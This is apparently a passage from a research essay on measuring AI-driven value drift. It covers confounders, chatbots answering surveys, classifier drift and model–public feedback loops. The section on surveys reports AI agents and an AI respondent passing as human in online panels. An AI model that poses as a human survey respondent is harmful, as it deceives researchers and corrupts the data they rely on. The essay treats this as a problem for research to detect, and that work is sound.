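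Selection is one of several other processes that could produce a positive *θ*, because model use varies with education and occupation. *The Politics of AI* reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans in the US workforce used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for education, and it reversed after further adjustment for occupation and industry. If graduates' opinions are changing for reasons unrelated to models, the change will still look like an effect of the models.

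People tend to make friends with people like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. A city planner's friends are more likely to use chatbots than a retired farmer's are, and the planner was probably more likely than the farmer to start favouring pedestrians anyway. Researchers can check for this by looking at surveys of the same people from before ChatGPT's release. If people whose friends later took up chatbots were already moving towards the models' answers, their friends' chatbot use can't have caused that earlier shift.

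Shared news causes a similar problem. A report on pedestrian deaths may reach the planner and her colleague on the same morning and change both their minds. The term *aᵢ* removes the report's effect only if the report reached all non-users equally. People in large cities probably see more such stories and know more chatbot users. Comparing neighbours who read the same newspapers would reduce this bias but not remove it.

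Differences in access to models could help trace a drift in values because they don't depend on whom people choose as friends. If an employer introduces a chatbot in some branches a year before others, researchers could survey employees' partners who don't use chatbots. If the chatbot is influencing values, they should shift first among the partners of employees in the early branches. Comparing countries with and without access is less promising, because people get around restrictions and the countries differ in their news and politics. Randomly assigning access would solve most of these problems, but it's hard to maintain for the years that a change in values may take.

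### When a model answers the survey

Some people let a chatbot fill in surveys for them, and this can look the same as value drift in the data. If a fraction *c* of the later answers comes from a model, the average moves by *c* × gap on every question, even if nobody's opinion has changed. The regression then gives *β* = *c*. In the example with five statements, 6% of respondents using a model this way would be enough to produce the slope of 0.06.

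Measured rates vary widely. Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of participants from the recruitment website Prolific and 83.7% of those from Mechanical Turk in the same five-minute survey. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though some of them may not have used a model. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, reported use is nearly one third in paid online tasks that involve a lot of text.

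Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a much lower figure from a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not written by a human. The study also flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector, which in a test flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to collaborate on the study, objects that outside researchers cannot check the detector. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reports that his own AI respondent had passed as human 99.8% of the time.

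The figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different behaviour. Xu and Malkin looked for people who got help from a model, while the study of 13 companies looked for survey responses that no human had written. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who get help from a model, AI agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a survey panel without human involvement. They argue that nobody has shown this last kind of agent operating on a large scale. One of the authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

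Survey participants who use a model to answer open questions may not use it for tick-box questions, which a test of values would use. But Xu and Malkin found that suspected model users answered six of nine tick-box questions differently from other participants. For example, they were more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms. The model may have supplied these answers, or the suspected users may have clicked at random, since a third of them failed a simple comprehension question, compared with 9% of the others.

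A panel of non-users could also include people who use models. None of the Prolific participants admitted to using a model, not even the 8% who had been copying and pasting. A study would count people like them as non-users and record the model's opinions as theirs. Face-to-face interviews avoid the problem, but switching to them partway through a study would change who takes part and how openly they answer.

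Researchers can also get opinions from speeches, articles or social media posts, but they increasingly use models to classify the texts. In the study of real conversations, pairs of models agreed only weakly on whether an answer was liberal, conservative or neutral, with an average kappa of 0.38. Zhang and colleagues had better results when they asked GPT-4o to score how strongly a response expressed a given value. Its scores correlated with those of three human judges about as well as the judges' scores correlated with one another, with all correlations between 0.735 and 0.804.

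A classifier whose mistakes change over time can create a false trend, while random mistakes mostly hide a real one. If researchers classify posts from 2021 with one model and posts from 2026 with its successor, a difference between the two models will look like a change in public opinion. They should use one fixed version of the model for all the years, hide the dates from it, and have people check a sample from each period.

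Changes in style can mislead even a fixed classifier. New AI-written websites are more positive in tone than other sites, and a classifier might score a cheerful tone as approval. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) followed the same Reddit authors before and after ChatGPT's release and found that anger scores fell slightly among active conservative-leaning authors. These authors may have become calmer or may have used ChatGPT to edit their comments.

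### When models learn from the people they influence

Developers train new models on recent text and on people's reactions to earlier models. Opinions that one model has influenced can therefore end up in the next model's training data and return to people in its answers. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop will make a population's beliefs less varied and eventually fix some of them in place, including false ones. They support the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and data from real conversations, which differ greatly in how much they can show about people.

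In the mathematical model, *N* − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity, each from their own imperfect measurements. They tell an AI what they believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result back. People treat the report as independent evidence although it includes their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. Each round makes everyone more confident. If *λ*₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and *λ*₂ is how much each person trusts the AI, beliefs fail to settle on the truth when

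(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief the same credence as one's own. With 100 people, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. But the result depends on the AI adding up everyone's confidence. If it averaged people's beliefs and were no more certain than a typical person, *λ*₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also assumes that there is a true answer, and it doesn't cover second-hand influence because it assumes that people never talk to one another.

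The simulation used 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows how GPT-4.1-Nano behaves when told to trust an authority, but people may change their opinions less easily.

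Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of real conversations from WildChat, a public website that gave access to ChatGPT's models. The full collection has 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users typed. Over the year, this variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three switches to a new model version they could test.

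The results were weaker in an analysis that followed individual heavy users to rule out a change in who was using the site. Variety fell after new versions on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, and not on the main one (*p* = 0.07). The GPT-4 data also have a four-month gap, which this analysis allowed for. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Users may have found new versions better for certain tasks and asked about a narrower range of subjects, without any change in their beliefs. The data cover only users, so they provide no evidence about non-users.

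Within a single conversation, a chatbot may change its position more than the person does. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who debated a motion with a chatbot changed their opinions only slightly more than people who read fixed statements, and the difference was not significant. The chatbot's position shifted clearly towards that of the person it was debating. This shift ends with the conversation unless a developer later trains a model on that conversation.

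If models do learn from changes in public opinion, the many-question test can reverse cause and effect. A model trained on text from 2025 may already reflect a change in values that surveys don't detect until 2026, so the public would seem to follow the model. Researchers should therefore measure the gap using models trained before the period under study. Old models with downloadable weights can still answer new questions, but for the chatbots most people use, researchers need answers that someone recorded at the time.
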